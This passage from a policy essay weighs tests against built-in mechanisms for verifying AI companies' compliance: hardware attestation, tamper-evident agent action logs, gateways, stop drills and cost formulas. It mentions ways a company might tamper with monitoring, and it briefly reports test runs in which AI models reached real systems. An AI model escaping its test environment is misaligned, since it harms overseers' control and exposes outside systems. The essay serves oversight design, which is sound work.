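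| 3 | Monitor the company for years with white-box access | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised chips | Several million dollars a year | Early 2027 |
| 4 | Verify continuously, with surprise inspections and several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year | Late 2027 |

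The scheme helps with the first question in the decision. An honest but careless company may need only level 2, where auditors check that the model they examined is the one in use. If the concern is fraud, level 2 isn't enough, however thorough the auditors are, because they assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

Level 4 relies on tamper-evident logs across the company's systems and on hardware attestation. Auditors would also hire teams to attack those mechanisms, and would take some chips apart to look for tampering. Anyone who wants the highest grade of audit therefore has to argue for built-in mechanisms as well. The grades also show that auditors are still needed once a mechanism is in place, which is why E′ in the example is $0.8 million and not zero.

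### The case for hardware guarantees

Supporters of hardware mechanisms have in mind future rules that rival governments would have to verify in each other's data centres. An inspector there can't rely on the goodwill of the company or its government. That answers the first question in the decision, so a slow mechanism's low score in the cost formula no longer matters.

Ansari finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least mature, and that developing them could take about as long as chip manufacturing stays concentrated enough for governments to require them. If that is right, advocates who wait until the mechanisms are ready would be too late in arguing for them.

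This supports funding research now more than it supports a mandate. Ansari suggests that regulators start by adapting chips' existing performance counters for use with cooperative cloud companies, and keep sealed guarantee processors for settings that need more assurance. A determined cheat could defeat the counters, but regulators would gain some years of experience with the readings before a treaty depended on them.

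### Design standards and performance standards

A *design standard* tells a company what to install, such as an electronic logging device in every truck. A *performance standard* sets a result, such as a limit on exhaust emissions, and lets the company choose how to achieve it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) adds a third type, which requires a company to analyse its own risks, plan for them and document what it does. The audit law in Illinois is close to this type.

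Coglianese and Lazer argue that performance standards work well when regulators can measure the result at a reasonable cost. Design standards work when an industry's firms are similar enough for one solution to fit them all. Rules about management suit cases where firms differ widely and the result is hard to measure, as is true of much of AI.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues for performance standards in AI. In Fathom's model, government sets outcome-based safety standards, licensed private organisations compete to verify that companies meet them, and companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and legal clarity. This would suit requirement (a), where verifiers can count failures. It would help less with (b) and (c), because verifiers can't measure compliance with either without a built-in mechanism to read. Because the scheme is optional, the companies with the most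 to hide may also choose not to join.

A performance standard is only as good as the test used to measure it, and Volkswagen broke one for years because the official test was easy to recognise. For (b) and (c), it is better to require a mechanism but define it by its performance. For the action log, the rule could require that every planted action appears and that an outsider can detect any altered entry within an hour. The company could then use a gateway or a better method that has yet to be invented.

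### The fear of lock-in

A rule that names one technology can stay in force after the reasons for choosing that technology no longer hold. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in a 1989 paper on competing technologies that an early lead can become permanent even for an inferior product, because each adoption makes the next more attractive. A legal mandate strengthens this effect, and vendors who sell the required product will lobby to keep the mandate.

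Numerical thresholds become outdated particularly fast. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Ansari notes that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, and that one group of researchers already recommends raising the threshold to 10<sup>26</sup>. If that pace continued for the 5.5 to 8 years a chip meter needs, the largest training runs would grow by a factor of about 2,000 to 65,000. A meter that only reports a count would still be useful by then, unlike one with today's limit fixed in its circuits.

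The cost formula can measure the cost of lock-in. Suppose the example mechanism works for four years, but then agents change so much that it no longer records what they do, and evaluation costs return to $3 million a year. If the company can switch the mechanism off, the left side is 0.84. If the law requires the company to keep running it for the remaining three years at $1 million a year, the sum inside the brackets is 4.8 − 3 − 2 = −0.2, so the campaign would lose money even if it succeeded.

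The ability to stop is worth $3 million in that example. But a chip maker may not invest in a feature that the law might drop before the next generation of chips. Long review periods make sense for hardware and short ones for software.

### What a proposal should contain

The proposal "Companies should keep tamper-evident logs" is too vague to adopt or test. A good proposal covers five points, illustrated here with the action log in requirement (c).

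| Part | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | What can an outsider read, and how? | The evaluator receives a hash every hour and can request any entry by account and time; each alert names the missing or altered entry |
| Threat model | Whom must it withstand? | A company engineer with full administrative rights who wants to hide an action, but not a government that has tampered with the chips |
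| Acceptance test | Which result would mean rejection? | One missing entry among 299 planted actions of each of six kinds, one successful attempt to bypass the gateway, or one alteration that goes undetected for an hour |
| Key-holder | Who can read, sign or switch it off? | Each customer holds the key to its own content, the evaluator keeps the hashes, and no single person can disable logging |
| Review date | When does the requirement lapse unless someone renews it? | Three years after it takes effect, or sooner if an attack succeeds |

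Marino and Lane point out that engineers can't tell what to repair from a single compliance score or a bare verdict of "non-compliant", so their proposed automated Inspector should identify the provision that the system breaks and the part of the system responsible. They also treat a wrong pass as worse than a false alarm, which is a good default for an acceptance test.

Proposals leave the threat model vague more often than any other part, though it has a large effect on cost. A log that withstands careless staff may need only a few weeks of software work. Protecting against the company's own administrators requires someone outside the company to hold evidence, and protecting against a government requires trusted chips.

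The acceptance test in the example uses 1,794 planted actions. Even at $41 each, they cost about $74,000 in total, which is small next to a building cost of $2 million. A vendor that objects to a test at that price may doubt that its product would pass.

### What to test while waiting

A campaign for built-in mechanisms takes years and may fail, so the evaluator should keep planting actions, comparing answers with a reference copy and running stop drills. These tests can show that a system fails a requirement, but not that it fully meets one, and the evaluator should say so when reporting the results.

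Good records of the tests themselves are easy to ask for now. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a trade-press commentary, asks whether an evaluator who discovers a faulty set-up three months later could tell which customers' results it had affected. The question is practical, because Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs in the summer of 2026 and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. The testing company Irregular later traced its customers' public disclosures to one underlying issue in a single scenario. The commentary recommends that every evaluation record which version ran, how the testers configured it, who approved it and what changed.

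The evaluator can also use the waiting time to replace guesses in the cost formula with measurements. A year of invoices gives E, and a list of the breaches that testing missed gives a first estimate of H. A pilot on a copy of the service can narrow the range for T.

The evaluator can calculate what such a pilot is worth. Suppose T is equally likely to be three years or six. Without further information, the campaign is worth an average of $1.38 million and costs $1 million, for an expected gain of $380,000. If a pilot revealed T first, the evaluator would go ahead only in the three-year case, and the expected gain would be half of $920,000, or $460,000. The pilot is therefore worth up to $80,000, and if it costs more, the evaluator should skip it and start the campaign.

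### The four requirements

| Requirement | Can an affordable test settle it? | Could a mechanism? | What to do | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Prohibited help in fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests | Yes, for ordinary use | No | Keep testing; ask for complete logs and attested connections, which make the samples more trustworthy | Grade random trials and stored answers |
| (b) Approved model only | Not against a dishonest company | Yes, if customers' software refuses any connection without a valid report | Argue for attestation on every connection | Compare answers with a reference copy after each release |
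| (c) Every agent action logged | No | Yes, if agents have no route around the gateway | Argue for a gateway log with hashes held outside the company | Plant actions, especially of the kinds a log is likely to miss |
| (d) Every agent halts on command | Only in part; a drill shows that the command worked that day | Largely; permissions that expire also stop agents nobody can find | Argue for expiring permissions and keep running drills | Run unannounced drills and disconnect the control server |

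The cost formula doesn't settle any of these four outright, but it can settle (b) for a customer who trusts the company and worries only about accidental changes large enough to show up in the answers. Suppose comparing answers after each release costs $50,000 a year, and attestation would add $100,000 a year to the computing bill by slowing the service down. Attestation would then cost more each year than the testing it replaces, whatever its chance of adoption, so the customer should stay with testing. A customer who suspects the company of switching models on purpose needs attestation even at that price.
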